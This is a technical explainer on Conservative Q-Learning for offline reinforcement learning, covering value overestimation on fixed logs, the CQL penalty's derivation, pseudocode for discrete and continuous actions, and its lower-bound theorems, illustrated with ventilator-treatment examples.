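# Conservative Q-Learning and errors in learned rewards

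## Learning from logged data and the problem of overestimated values

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) is an algorithm for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a decision-making policy from a fixed log of past behaviour and makes no new trials. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Ordinary methods tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from the log. CQL is one remedy, distinguished by a penalty that lowers the estimated value of actions the log covers poorly. A separate difficulty arises when the reward, the number that marks how good each step was, is itself an estimate fitted to human judgements.

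In reinforcement learning, a program usually learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what happens and adjusts. This is unacceptable in a hospital. Levine, Kumar and colleagues write in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient even with a fully trained policy, and would not use a half-trained one at all. Training in a simulator is also difficult, because accurate models of human biology and psychology are hard to build, as Jiang and Xie point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025). But hospitals do keep records of what their staff did and what followed.

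### The basic terms

One example is mechanical ventilation, in which a machine supports a patient's breathing in intensive care and staff adjust it repeatedly over hours or days. In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022) trained a CQL system named DeepVent on records of this treatment from a Boston hospital.

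The state, s, is the information available at one step. In DeepVent it consists of 36 variables, including age, heart rate and blood chemistry, taken over a four-hour window. The action, a, is the choice made at that step. DeepVent chooses the volume of each breath, the pressure that remains in the lungs after breathing out, and the fraction of oxygen in the air. Each setting has seven possible ranges, which makes 343 actions. The reward, r, is a number for that step. DeepVent's reward is +1 at the end of the episode if the patient survives for 90 days and −1 if not, with smaller intermediate rewards for changes in a standard score of illness severity. After the action the patient moves to a new state, s′. The usual mathematical model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities for s′ depend only on the current state and action.

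The return is the sum of all rewards from some step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly a reward's weight falls with delay. With one step per hour, a reward 100 hours away has about 37% of its full weight at γ = 0.99 and almost none at γ = 0.9.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy, π_β, is the one that produced the log. In a hospital, it is a mixture of many clinicians' habits, and nobody has written it down. Coverage is how often the log contains a given action in a given state, and an action with no coverage in a state is unlogged there. Even large logs leave most possibilities unlogged. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, combined three public databases into a log of 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million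 hours of ventilation. Their six ventilator settings allow 26,880 combinations, but only 1,870 ever occur. Clinicians avoid some of the others for good reason. For example, very small breaths with very little oxygen in them could deprive the organs of oxygen. A combination that occurs somewhere in the log may still not occur in patients like the one being treated.

The Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following policy π. With an accurate Q-function for the best possible policy, an agent can choose well by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

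### The Bellman update

A Q-function satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q^π(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states s′ and over the actions a′ that π would choose there. For the best possible policy, the highest-valued next action replaces the average over a′:

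Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

The Bellman update turns the equation into a learning rule. It computes the right-hand side with the current estimates and uses the result as a target for the left-hand side. Learning one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. If every round updates every state and action exactly, the estimates converge to the correct values, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. When γ = 0.9, less than a tenth of the original error remains after 22 rounds.

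Q-learning applies the rule to individual records, each holding a state, an action, a reward and the next state:

1. Take a record (s, a, r, s′).
2. Compute the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over every available action a′.
3. Move the estimate Q(s, a) part of the way towards the target.
4. Repeat over many records, then use the policy that picks the highest-valued action in each state.

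When there are many states, a neural network replaces the table of values, and step 3 becomes a small adjustment to the network's weights. When actions are continuous, such as the torques of a robot's joints, finding the maximum in step 2 is hard. Actor-critic methods therefore train two networks. The critic estimates Q for the current policy, using an action sampled from that policy in its target. The actor, which is the policy, then shifts towards actions for which the critic's estimates are high. Training alternates between evaluating the policy and improving it, so it still maximises Q, but gradually and through the actor.

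Ordinarily, an agent trained with either method also acts in its environment and adds new records to the data during training. The simplest offline version omits this step and changes nothing else.

### Why the update fails on a fixed log

The trouble enters with the target. The reward and the next state come from the log, but the next action a′ comes from the maximisation or the actor, and the log may hold no example of it in that state. During training this mismatch affects only actions, as Levine and colleagues explain, since every state at which the update evaluates Q is a logged one. (Once the policy is in use it can also wander into unfamiliar states, which is a further problem.)

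When Q-learning stores its values in a table, an action missing from the log keeps the arbitrary value the programmer gave it at the start. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proved in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) that tabular Q-learning on a fixed log finds the best policy for an altered environment, in which every unlogged action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to that initial value. A neural network instead extrapolates the value from other states and actions. The estimate may be reasonable or far off, and the log has no record of the action's outcome to check it against.

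Overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out, because the learner chooses the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose that at the last decision of a treatment four ventilator settings are equally good, each with a true value of 0.50. Two are common in the log, and the network estimates their values at 0.49 and 0.51. The other two never appear in the log, and the network estimates theirs at 0.30 and 0.70. The four estimates average 0.50, but the highest is 0.70. The learner selects an unlogged setting because its estimate is too high.

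The target for the preceding step now contains 0.70 where it should contain 0.50. With γ = 0.9 and no intermediate rewards, the excess travels backwards like this:

| Point in the treatment | True value | Estimated value | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last decision | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| One step earlier | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Two steps earlier | 0.405 | 0.567 | 0.162 |

Discounting shrinks the excess a little at each step, but the excess can still change a decision. Suppose the log also covers an alternative setting well two steps before the end, and the learner correctly estimates its value at 0.48. The path in the table is worth only 0.405, but the learner chooses it because its estimated value is 0.567. The learner makes the wrong choice between two logged actions because it overestimated the value of an unlogged one.

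The effect in the ventilator example is general, and van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a lower bound on it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. If a state has m actions of equal true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have an average square of C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). In the ventilator example this minimum is about 0.08, and the actual excess is 0.20. They also cite an older result by Thrun and Schwartz for errors spread evenly between −u and +u, where the excess in the target can reach γu(m − 1)/(m + 1). Before discounting, that is a third of u with two actions and 99.9% of u with 1,870, because with so many actions at least one estimate is almost certain to be far too high.

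Fresh errors can also join the inherited ones at every step. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019), Kumar, Tucker and colleagues write ζ_k for the total error of the Q-function after k rounds and δ_k for the new error of round k, meaning the gap between the estimate and its own target. Then

ζ_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[ζ_{k−1}(s′, a′)]

If the new error can be as large as d everywhere, this bound rises towards d/(1 − γ), which is 10d at γ = 0.9 and 100d at γ = 0.99. This is the worst case, and real errors are often well below it. But training directly reduces δ only for the states and actions in the log.

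In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same overestimation is often harmless and sometimes useful. A program that overrates an untested action tries it, gets a lower reward than it predicted and lowers the estimate. Trying the action also helps the program explore. In offline learning, the program can't try the action, so the 0.70 stays in the targets and training continues to build on it.

### The failure in practice

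Fujimoto and colleagues isolated the effect with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They trained two copies of a standard actor-critic method side by side for a million steps. Both learned from the same stored experience, but only one controlled the robot and collected it. The passive copy did worse in every trial, and its value estimates grew without settling. Because the algorithm and data were identical, the difference came from whether the learner could test its own choices. Even when the method was trained on a log from an expert policy, it soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken.

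Kumar and colleagues (2019) found that adding samples did not fix the overestimation on a simulated running robot with expert data. The policy's estimated values were large and positive, while its actual returns were negative. More data of the same kind cannot provide coverage of the situations the target policy reaches. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of learning guarantees, that reliable improvement is impossible without that coverage unless one makes further assumptions.

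Double Q-learning, and its neural-network version, Double DQN, reduce maximisation bias by choosing the next action with one set of weights and evaluating it with another. If the first set overestimates an action by chance, the second may not. The correction is only partial even in ordinary use (*Deep Double Q-learning*, 2025). Offline, the problem is harder because both sets of weights are trained on the same log, which contains no outcomes for unlogged actions.

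Kondrup and colleagues found this overestimation in ventilator records when they compared DeepVent with a Double DQN policy trained on the same data. The largest possible return was 1, but the Double DQN policy's estimated value at the start of treatment averaged more than 1, and was higher still for patients with unusual characteristics. The policy often recommended breaths above 15 ml per kilogram of ideal body weight, where the usual optimum is 4 to 8, and pressures that physicians rarely used. DeepVent's estimates stayed below 1, and it mostly recommended settings in ordinary clinical ranges. Neither policy was used to treat patients, and the estimates come from a procedure that itself runs Bellman updates on the logged data. A value above 1 therefore shows that the estimation failed, but it doesn't show how the patients would have fared.

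The standard update does not always fail. Levine and colleagues describe a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts by robots, although further practice improved it considerably. They also observe that ordinary actor-critic methods can do very well when the behaviour policy chose its actions uniformly at random, since the log then covers every action. The risk of failure depends on how far the actions selected by the maximisation can differ from those in the log.

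Before CQL, researchers dealt with overestimated values in two main ways. One was to constrain the policy to actions that the behaviour policy might plausibly have taken. The other was to estimate the uncertainty of each value, for instance from the disagreement among several separately trained Q-functions, and subtract it from the value before the policy chose an action. CQL instead adds a penalty to the Q-function's training objective, without constraining the policy.

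All of these concern the second half of the Bellman target, the value of the next action. The first half, the reward, has so far been treated as known, but even in the clinic that assumption is debatable. DeepVent's main reward is survival, but Yousuf and colleagues argue that mortality is a poor measure of ventilation because it depends so much on the underlying disease. They instead reward ventilator-free days and vital signs within safe ranges. Values learned with their reward had a correlation of 0.37 with time in the safe ranges, compared with 0.04 for values learned with a reward that combined mortality and safe ranges. The choice of reward can thus change how the same algorithm, trained on the same log, ranks treatments.

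For many tasks, nobody can write down a satisfactory reward formula, so developers fit a reward model, r̂, to human judgements of behaviour. The reward in the target is then also an estimate, and it can be wrong even for an action that appears in the log thousands of times. This leaves uncertainty about both the value of actions missing from the log and the reward for actions in it.

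## How the penalty lowers the value of poorly covered actions

CQL keeps the Bellman target but adds two terms to the training objective, which in an ordinary method measures only the gap between the estimated values and their targets. One term lowers the values of a chosen set of actions, and the other raises the values of the actions in the log. If the policy favours an action that the log rarely contains, the first term lowers its value a lot and the second does little to raise it.

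### Building the objective

The starting point is the Bellman error. Let y(s, a) be the Bellman target, averaged over all the records that share the same state and action. Training minimises

½ · E[(Q(s, a) − y(s, a))²]

where E is the average over the log and the ½ only simplifies the derivative. In a table of values, the minimum is at Q = y for every logged action. The values of unlogged actions do not appear in the expression.

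The next step is to choose a distribution over actions, μ(a|s), and add the average value of its actions, multiplied by the penalty weight α:

α · E_μ[Q(s, a)] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − y(s, a))²]

E_μ takes its states from the log and its actions from μ. It uses logged states because the ordinary update evaluates Q only there. An obvious choice for μ is the current policy, whose actions are used to compute the targets. On its own, the new term would push values down forever. But for a logged action, the squared error stops the decline because it grows as the value moves away from its target. Levine and colleagues describe logged actions as "anchored" by the Bellman error.

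This version also lowers actions that the log covers well, if μ includes them. Kumar and colleagues therefore subtract the average value of the logged actions:

α · (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − y(s, a))²]

E_β averages over states and actions from the log. It enters the penalty with a minus sign, so minimising the penalty pushes up the values of logged actions. If μ equals the behaviour policy, the two averages cancel and the penalty is zero.

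Removing the upward push lowered the average return in two of three tests that Kumar and colleagues ran on the simulated hopping robot. The return fell from 1,866 to 1,028 with a log from a single mediocre policy, and from 1,563 to 865 with a log from several policies. It hardly changed with a log that combined mediocre and expert behaviour (3,628 against 3,610).

### The exact update for a table of values

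When the Q-function is a table, each value can move independently and the minimum has an exact formula. In one state, the terms that contain Q(s, a) are

α · μ(a|s) · Q(s, a) − α · π_β(a|s) · Q(s, a) + ½ · π_β(a|s) · (Q(s, a) − y(s, a))²

The frequency of the state multiplies all three terms, so it drops out. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(s, a) to zero gives

α · (μ(a|s) − π_β(a|s)) + π_β(a|s) · (Q(s, a) − y(s, a)) = 0

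and dividing by π_β(a|s) gives

new Q(s, a) = y(s, a) − α · (μ(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1)

The penalty leaves an action's value below its Bellman target if μ chooses the action more often than the log does, and above the target if μ chooses it less often. The formula includes the behaviour policy, but unlike many earlier methods, CQL doesn't need a separate model of it. The behaviour policy enters through the number of records that hold each action, because the value of an action with few records is pulled less strongly toward its target.

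Take a state with three actions, a penalty weight of α = 1, and μ equal to the current policy:

| Action | Frequency in the log (π_β) | Probability under the policy (π) | Ratio π/π_β | Adjustment to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | −5 |

The policy chooses C six times as often as the log does, so C loses 5 points. The average adjustment under the policy is

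0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −2.78

This is minus the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy departs from the behaviour policy. The divergence is the sum over actions of π²/π_β, minus 1, which here is 0.08 + 0.1 + 3.6 − 1 = 2.78. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, so the penalty never raises the policy's average value in a single update. Kumar and colleagues use this fact to prove their lower-bound theorems. Under the behaviour policy, the average adjustment is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0. The penalty thus moves value from actions the policy takes more often than the behaviour policy does to actions it takes less often, without changing the average value of the logged behaviour.

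Without the upward push, the three adjustments would be −0.4, −0.5 and −6. Each is lower by α, so in a table the upward push raises the overall level of the values without changing the ranking of actions within a state. Without it, even the logged behaviour would lose α at every step, which would make ending an episode look attractive in tasks where episodes can end early. This may be partly why the hopping robot, whose episodes end when it falls, did worse without the upward push.

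The adjustments depend on proportions, not on the amount of data. Action C loses 5 points whether the log holds ten visits to the state or ten million. This distinguishes CQL from methods that subtract an estimate of uncertainty, which should shrink as records accumulate. Kumar and colleagues do describe a modification that divides by the number of records, n(s, a):

new Q(s, a) = y(s, a) − α · (μ(a|s) − π_β(a|s))/n(s, a)

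With 1,000 visits to the example state, C has 100 records and its adjustment shrinks from −5 to −0.005.

### The penalty as a change to the reward

Writing out the Bellman target and regrouping gives

new Q(s, a) = [r(s, a) − α · (μ(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1)] + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

This is an ordinary Bellman update with the term in square brackets as the reward. Kumar and colleagues interpret it the same way in one of their proofs. So in the tabular case, CQL evaluates a policy as if the reward at each step included a penalty for actions the policy chooses more often than they appear in the log, and a bonus for actions it chooses less often.

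The penalty propagates backwards through the targets, as rewards do. If the policy's departure from the logged data produced a penalty of 2.78 in every state and γ were 0.9, the total reduction in value would be 2.78/(1 − 0.9) = 27.8. DeepVent's returns cannot exceed 1, so a penalty of that size would far outweigh them. The value of α therefore has to suit the scale of the rewards.

An ordinary reward is part of the task and stays the same during training, whereas the penalty changes with the policy and vanishes if the policy returns to the frequencies in the log. The penalty also does not depend on whether the target is correct. A rare action with an excellent and accurately estimated outcome receives the same penalty as a rare action with an overestimated one, provided both actions have the same frequencies under the policy and in the log. An error in a learned reward appears inside the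 same square brackets, but its size need not depend on coverage.

### Choosing which actions to push down

With μ set to the current policy, a cautious procedure would evaluate each policy fully before improving it, which is slow. Kumar and colleagues instead let μ approximate the policy that would maximise the current Q-function. At every step, μ solves its own small problem, which is to find the distribution with the highest average value. Left alone, it would put all its weight on one action. They spread it out by adding its entropy, −Σ μ(a) · log μ(a), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The problem in each state is then to maximise

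Σ μ(a) · Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a) · log μ(a)

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each action to a common constant gives log μ(a) = Q(s, a) − constant, so

μ(a) = exp(Q(s, a))/Z, with Z = Σ exp(Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. This is the softmax distribution. Substituting log μ(a) = Q(s, a) − log Z into the expression being maximised leaves only log Z. The distribution μ has disappeared, and the objective becomes

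α · E[log Σ exp(Q(s, b)) − Q(s, a)] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − y(s, a))²]

This version is CQL(H), where H stands for entropy. The log-sum-exp is a smoothed maximum that is never below the highest value and, with m actions, exceeds it by at most log m. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, identifies it with the "soft" value of a state in methods that reward a policy for staying random.

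Levine and colleagues observe that the largest Q-value dominates the log-sum-exp, so the penalty mostly lowers whichever action has the highest estimate. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly describes CQL as lowering the peaks of the current Q-function. How strongly the penalty favors the highest estimate depends on the scale of the values. The four ventilator settings in the earlier example had estimates of 0.49, 0.51, 0.30 and 0.70, which give softmax weights of 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.30. The overestimated fourth setting therefore gets only slightly more downward pressure than the others. If all four values were ten times as large, it would get 77% of the pressure. Adding a temperature τ changes the penalty to τ · log Σ exp(Q/τ) and has the same effect as rescaling, so a small τ concentrates the penalty on the highest values.

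The derivative of the log-sum-exp with respect to one action's value is that action's softmax weight. The table update therefore has the same form as before, with the softmax of the new Q-values replacing μ. Q is now on both sides of the equation, so there is no simple closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it iteratively. In the next example, α is 1 and the rare action has the highest target. In the third column, μ is fixed at the softmax of the targets (0.11, 0.11 and 0.79). In the last column, the weights change along with the values.

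| Frequency in the log | Bellman target | New value with μ fixed | New value under CQL(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.79 | 1.26 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 3 | −3.87 | 1.04 |

With μ fixed, the rare action's value drops almost 7 points. Under CQL(H), the action's softmax weight shrinks as its value falls, so its value settles just below the other two. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds the log-sum-exp form better controlled in practice, because it concentrates the penalty on high-valued candidates, while the linear form penalizes every sampled action equally. In both columns the rare action ends up ranked last, which prevents a mistake if its target of 3 was an overestimate but makes the learner give up the best action if the target was right.

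Kumar and colleagues also derive a more general version, CQL(ρ), that replaces the entropy with a penalty on how far μ differs from a reference distribution ρ. The optimal μ(a) is proportional to ρ(a) · exp(Q(s, a)). A uniform ρ gives CQL(H), up to a constant. Their other choice for ρ is the policy from the previous round. The downward push then acts on an average over that policy's actions, with more weight on those with high values.

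The two versions did well on different tasks. Kumar and colleagues tested both on D4RL, a widely used set of logged datasets for simulated control, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. CQL(ρ) scored 55.8 and CQL(H) 37.5 on manipulating a pen with a robotic hand, learning from logged human demonstrations. CQL(ρ) scored 4.6 and CQL(H) 61.2 on moving a four-legged robot through a medium-sized maze. Kumar and colleagues attribute CQL(ρ)'s advantage on the hand task to the difficulty of estimating the log-sum-exp when actions have many dimensions. A third variant, CQL(var), penalises the variance of the Q-values across the actions in a state.

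### Actions that never appear in the log

For an unlogged action, π_β is zero and the table formula divides by zero. Kumar and colleagues avoid this in their derivation by assuming that every action has nonzero frequency in every logged state. Without this assumption, an unlogged action has no Bellman error and no upward push, so the only term in the objective that contains its value is α · μ(a|s) · Q(s, a). The derivative of this term with respect to Q(s, a) is a positive constant, so each training step lowers the value by the same amount and the objective has no minimum.

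The log-sum-exp slows the fall but doesn't stop it. The downward pressure is now α times the action's softmax weight, which shrinks as the value drops but never reaches zero. Once the value is far below the others, it falls by only about 2.3 points each time the total number of training steps grows tenfold. This does little harm when the values are stored in a table. Even if the action's arbitrary starting value is the highest in the state, the penalty eventually lowers it below the values of the logged actions, and the maximisation no longer selects it. A policy that always takes the highest-valued action is unaffected by how far below them it falls.

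A neural network cannot change one value without changing others, because all its values depend on the same weights. In Kumar and colleagues' analysis of a single gradient step, lowering the value of one action changes the value of another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients, ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(s′, a′), which measures how much the two values depend on the same weights. When the penalty lowers the value of an unlogged action, the values of similar logged actions tend to fall too. The Bellman errors of those logged actions then grow and pull the shared weights back, which can also stop the unlogged action's value from falling.

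An extreme case has only one weight, w. Suppose the network gives a logged action the value w and an unlogged action the value 1.2w, and the logged action's target is 0.50. Without a penalty, w settles at 0.50, and the unlogged action wins with 0.60. If μ puts all its weight on the unlogged action, the objective is

α · (1.2w − w) + ½ · (w − 0.5)²

and its minimum is at w = 0.5 − 0.2α. With α = 1, the logged action has a value of 0.30 and the unlogged one 0.36. The unlogged value has stopped falling, but the penalty has also dragged the logged action below its target, and the ranking is still wrong. Real networks have many weights and can separate the two actions much better. Even so, *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) reports that CQL often penalises values too much both inside and outside the log, which makes the policy overly cautious. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*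 lists several other papers that found it more pessimistic than necessary.

Kumar and colleagues checked the ranking on the hopping robot. At intervals during training, they sampled random actions in logged states, took the highest Q-value among them, and subtracted the Q-value of the logged action. A positive difference means that the Q-function rates at least one sampled action above the logged one. They compared CQL with an earlier method that constrains the policy but doesn't penalize the Q-function. With expert data, the difference under the earlier method was always positive and kept growing, and the policy eventually deteriorated. Under CQL the difference was generally negative, and the policy did not deteriorate over the same number of steps. The penalty can therefore produce the intended ranking in a network, although the table formula no longer gives the exact values.

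The penalty addresses unfamiliar actions in states that appear in the log. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) notes that CQL has no explicit mechanism for states outside the log.

### The training loop

With a limited set of actions, the program can compute the log-sum-exp exactly by evaluating every action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025), which applies CQL to the control of mobile networks, adds the penalty to the Double DQN loss. The loop looks like this:

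```
start with a Q-network θ and a copy of it, θ_old
repeat:
    draw a batch of records (s, a, r, s′) from the log
    a* = the action with the highest Q_θ(s′, ·)
    y  = r + γ · Q_θ_old(s′, a*)       (y = r if the episode ended)
    bellman = ½ · mean[ (Q_θ(s, a) − y)² ]
    penalty = mean[ log Σ_b exp(Q_θ(s, b)) − Q_θ(s, a) ]
    adjust θ to reduce  bellman + α · penalty
    move θ_old towards θ
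use the policy that picks the highest Q_θ(s, ·)
```

The penalty is the only new term in the sum. The logged action a serves as the sample from the behaviour policy, so raising its value needs no extra data. The copy θ_old, known as a target network, changes slowly, which keeps the targets from shifting with every step. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, found the target network essential for CQL in a simulated pricing task, because without it the penalty made bootstrapping more unstable.

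With continuous actions, the sum over actions becomes an integral that the program has to estimate from samples. The method is importance sampling, in which each sample counts in inverse proportion to its probability density. For any density q that covers all the actions,

∫ exp(Q(s, a)) da = E_q[exp(Q(s, a))/q(a)]

Kumar and colleagues average two such estimates, one with N = 10 actions drawn uniformly and one with 10 drawn from the current policy. The uniform samples cover the whole range of actions, while the policy's samples concentrate where the policy already expects high values. They build this version on soft actor-critic, an actor-critic method that rewards the policy for staying random:

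```
start with a critic θ, a copy θ_old, and an actor φ
repeat:
    draw a batch of records (s, a, r, s′) from the log
    draw a′ from π_φ(·|s′)
    y = r + γ · Q_θ_old(s′, a′)        (y = r if the episode ended)
    draw b_1 … b_N uniformly, with density u
    draw c_1 … c_N from π_φ(·|s)
    L = log[ (1/2N) · Σ_i exp(Q_θ(s, b_i)) / u
           + (1/2N) · Σ_i exp(Q_θ(s, c_i)) / π_φ(c_i|s) ]
    bellman = ½ · mean[ (Q_θ(s, a) − y)² ]
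    penalty = mean[ L − Q_θ(s, a) ]
    adjust θ to reduce  bellman + α · penalty
    draw d from π_φ(·|s)
    adjust φ to increase  mean[ Q_θ(s, d) − log π_φ(d|s) ]
    move θ_old towards θ
use the policy π_φ
```

The actor's update is the usual one, so the actor avoids poorly covered actions only because the critic now gives them lower values. Kumar and colleagues report that the change adds about 20 lines of code to a standard implementation. In the maze tasks and the tasks where a robot arm operates kitchen appliances, they sometimes got better results by drawing ten next actions and using the highest-valued one in the target.

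The log-sum-exp estimate is least reliable when actions have many dimensions. If an action has 24 components, each between −1 and 1, the possible actions fill a volume of 2²⁴, or about 17 million, and twenty samples must represent all of it. A few samples with large weights can then dominate the estimate and make it vary widely from one batch to the next. CQL(ρ) avoids these weights, and the instructions for *Code for Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* describe it as the version without importance sampling.

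Common implementations add a third group of samples, drawn from the policy at the next state s′ but evaluated at s. Tianshou, a reinforcement learning library, joins the Q-values of all three groups before taking the log-sum-exp. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) tried 10, 30 and 50 samples per group and got its best results with 50, although the improved version also changed the learning rate and the type of network unit.

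The extra samples slow training, since the critic has to evaluate dozens of actions for every record. According to the documentation of CORL, a collection of offline reinforcement learning programs, training CQL with continuous actions takes about four times as long as training the underlying actor-critic method. The documentation also describes CQL with discrete actions as simple and fast, because one pass through the network gives the values of all the actions in a state.

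## What the lower-bound guarantees promise and assume

Kumar and colleagues prove theorems about CQL, most of them for values stored in a table. The central theorems show that if the penalty weight is large enough, the estimated value of a policy is a lower bound on its true value, so a policy chosen for its high estimate performs at least as well as estimated.

### From every action to the policy's average

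Theorem 3.1 concerns the simpler objective, which pushes down the values of actions drawn from μ and has no upward push. Each update leaves an action α · μ/π_β below its target, and these reductions accumulate over later steps. Write S[x] for the expected discounted sum of a quantity x over the present step and all later ones, when the policy π chooses the later actions. Then

Q̂(s, a) ≤ Q^π(s, a) − α · S[μ/π_β] + S[c/√n]

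where Q̂ is CQL's estimate, Q^π is the true value, and n is the number of records with a given state and action. The last term allows for luck, since a few fortunate records can make an action look better than it is. Its constant is c = C · R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward and C reflects how much rewards and next states vary. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and a smaller δ makes C larger. If α is large enough for the second term to outweigh the third, no action in a logged state has an estimate above its true value. If the targets are exact, any positive α will do.

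A learner doesn't need a lower bound on every action, because it judges a policy by the average value of the actions the policy takes. Theorem 3.2 bounds this average, V̂(s), for the full objective with the upward push and with μ equal to the policy:

V̂(s) ≤ V^π(s) − α · S[D] + S[c/√n]

D(s) = Σ π(a|s) · (π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1)

Here n is the number of records from each state. CQL can now overestimate individual actions. In the earlier three-action example, with frequencies in the log of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, policy probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and α = 1, action C lost 5 points but action A gained 0.6. If this is the last decision and the targets are exact, CQL overestimates A by 0.6 but still underestimates the policy's average value by 2.78. The first objective would underestimate that average by 3.78, so the second bound is tighter.

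The upward push has to act on the logged actions. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any other distribution there is some policy whose value the penalty raises. Suppose the log splits evenly between two actions, but the upward push uses proportions of 90% and 10%. A policy halfway between, with 70% and 30%, then has an average "penalty" of

0.7 × (0.7 − 0.9)/0.5 + 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.1)/0.5 = −0.16

which is a bonus, and the lower bound fails.

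Kumar and colleagues also checked the bound with neural networks on the simulated hopping robot. They subtracted the policy's actual discounted return from its average estimated value over the logged states, so a negative difference means the estimate was a lower bound. They compared CQL with the lowest estimate from 20 separately trained Q-functions and with BEAR, a method that constrains the policy.

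| Source of the log | CQL(H) | First objective | Lowest of 20 Q-functions | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre and expert policies | −43.2 | −151.4 | 24,050 | 65.9 |
| Several policies | −10.9 | −22.9 | 2,470 | 1,399.5 |
| One mediocre policy | −7.5 | −156.7 | 885,000 | 4.3 |

Only the two conservative objectives gave lower bounds, and of the two, CQL(H) was closer to the true values in all three cases. The differences are averages over states, so they could mask overestimates in some states.

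### When the policy changes between updates

Theorem 3.2 assumes that the penalty acts on the same policy whose value is being estimated. But in training, the policy changes after each update. If the policy in the example switched entirely to A, its estimated value would be 0.6 too high, even though the estimate for the old policy was too low.

Theorem 3.3 limits this movement. Let π_Q be the softmax of the current Q-values, which is the distribution that CQL(H) pushes down, and let ε be the largest total variation distance between π_Q and the next policy. (Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.) The estimate remains a lower bound if

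D(s) ≥ ε · max over a of π_Q(a|s)/π_β(a|s)

with D computed for π_Q. The left side is the underestimation that the penalty creates, and the right side is the most that the change of policy can undo. If π_Q has the example's probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, then D is 2.78, the largest ratio is 6, and ε can be up to 0.46. The switch to A is a distance of 0.8. For a distribution closer to the log, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, D is only 0.125 and the limit on ε falls to about 0.06. The policy therefore has to change more slowly when it is near the logged behaviour. Kumar and colleagues cite this theorem as the reason for giving the policy a lower learning rate than the Q-function.

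Theorem 3.4 describes how the penalty affects the choice between familiar and unfamiliar actions. The penalty lowers the average value under μ but not that of the logged behaviour, so each update widens the gap between the two averages by α · D, where D is now Σ μ · (μ/π_β − 1). This happens whether or not the logged actions are really better. Errors inherited from the previous round can narrow the gap. If they favour μ by one point in the example, α must exceed 1/2.78, or 0.36, for the estimated gap to be larger than the true one. Kumar and colleagues call the update "gap-expanding".

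### The objective that CQL maximises

The penalty is equivalent to a change in the reward, so the policy with the highest CQL value also maximises an ordinary return minus a charge. Theorem 3.5 gives the exact form:

J(π, M̂) − α/(1 − γ) · E[D(s)]

M̂ is the environment estimated from the log, in which each action leads to next states with their observed frequencies and earns its average logged reward. J(π, M̂) is the policy's expected return in M̂. E averages over the states the policy visits in M̂, with earlier visits weighted more heavily, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) converts the average penalty per step into a discounted total.

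The charge D is the chi-squared divergence from the earlier example. The usual definition of that divergence is the sum of squared differences, each divided by the logged frequency. Expanding the square gives

Σ (π − π_β)²/π_β = Σ π²/π_β − 2 · Σ π + Σ π_β = Σ π²/π_β − 1

because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The last expression equals Σ π · (π/π_β − 1), which is D. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a policy with the example's divergence of 2.78 in every state would need an extra return of at least 2.78 in M̂ to beat the behaviour policy, which pays no charge.

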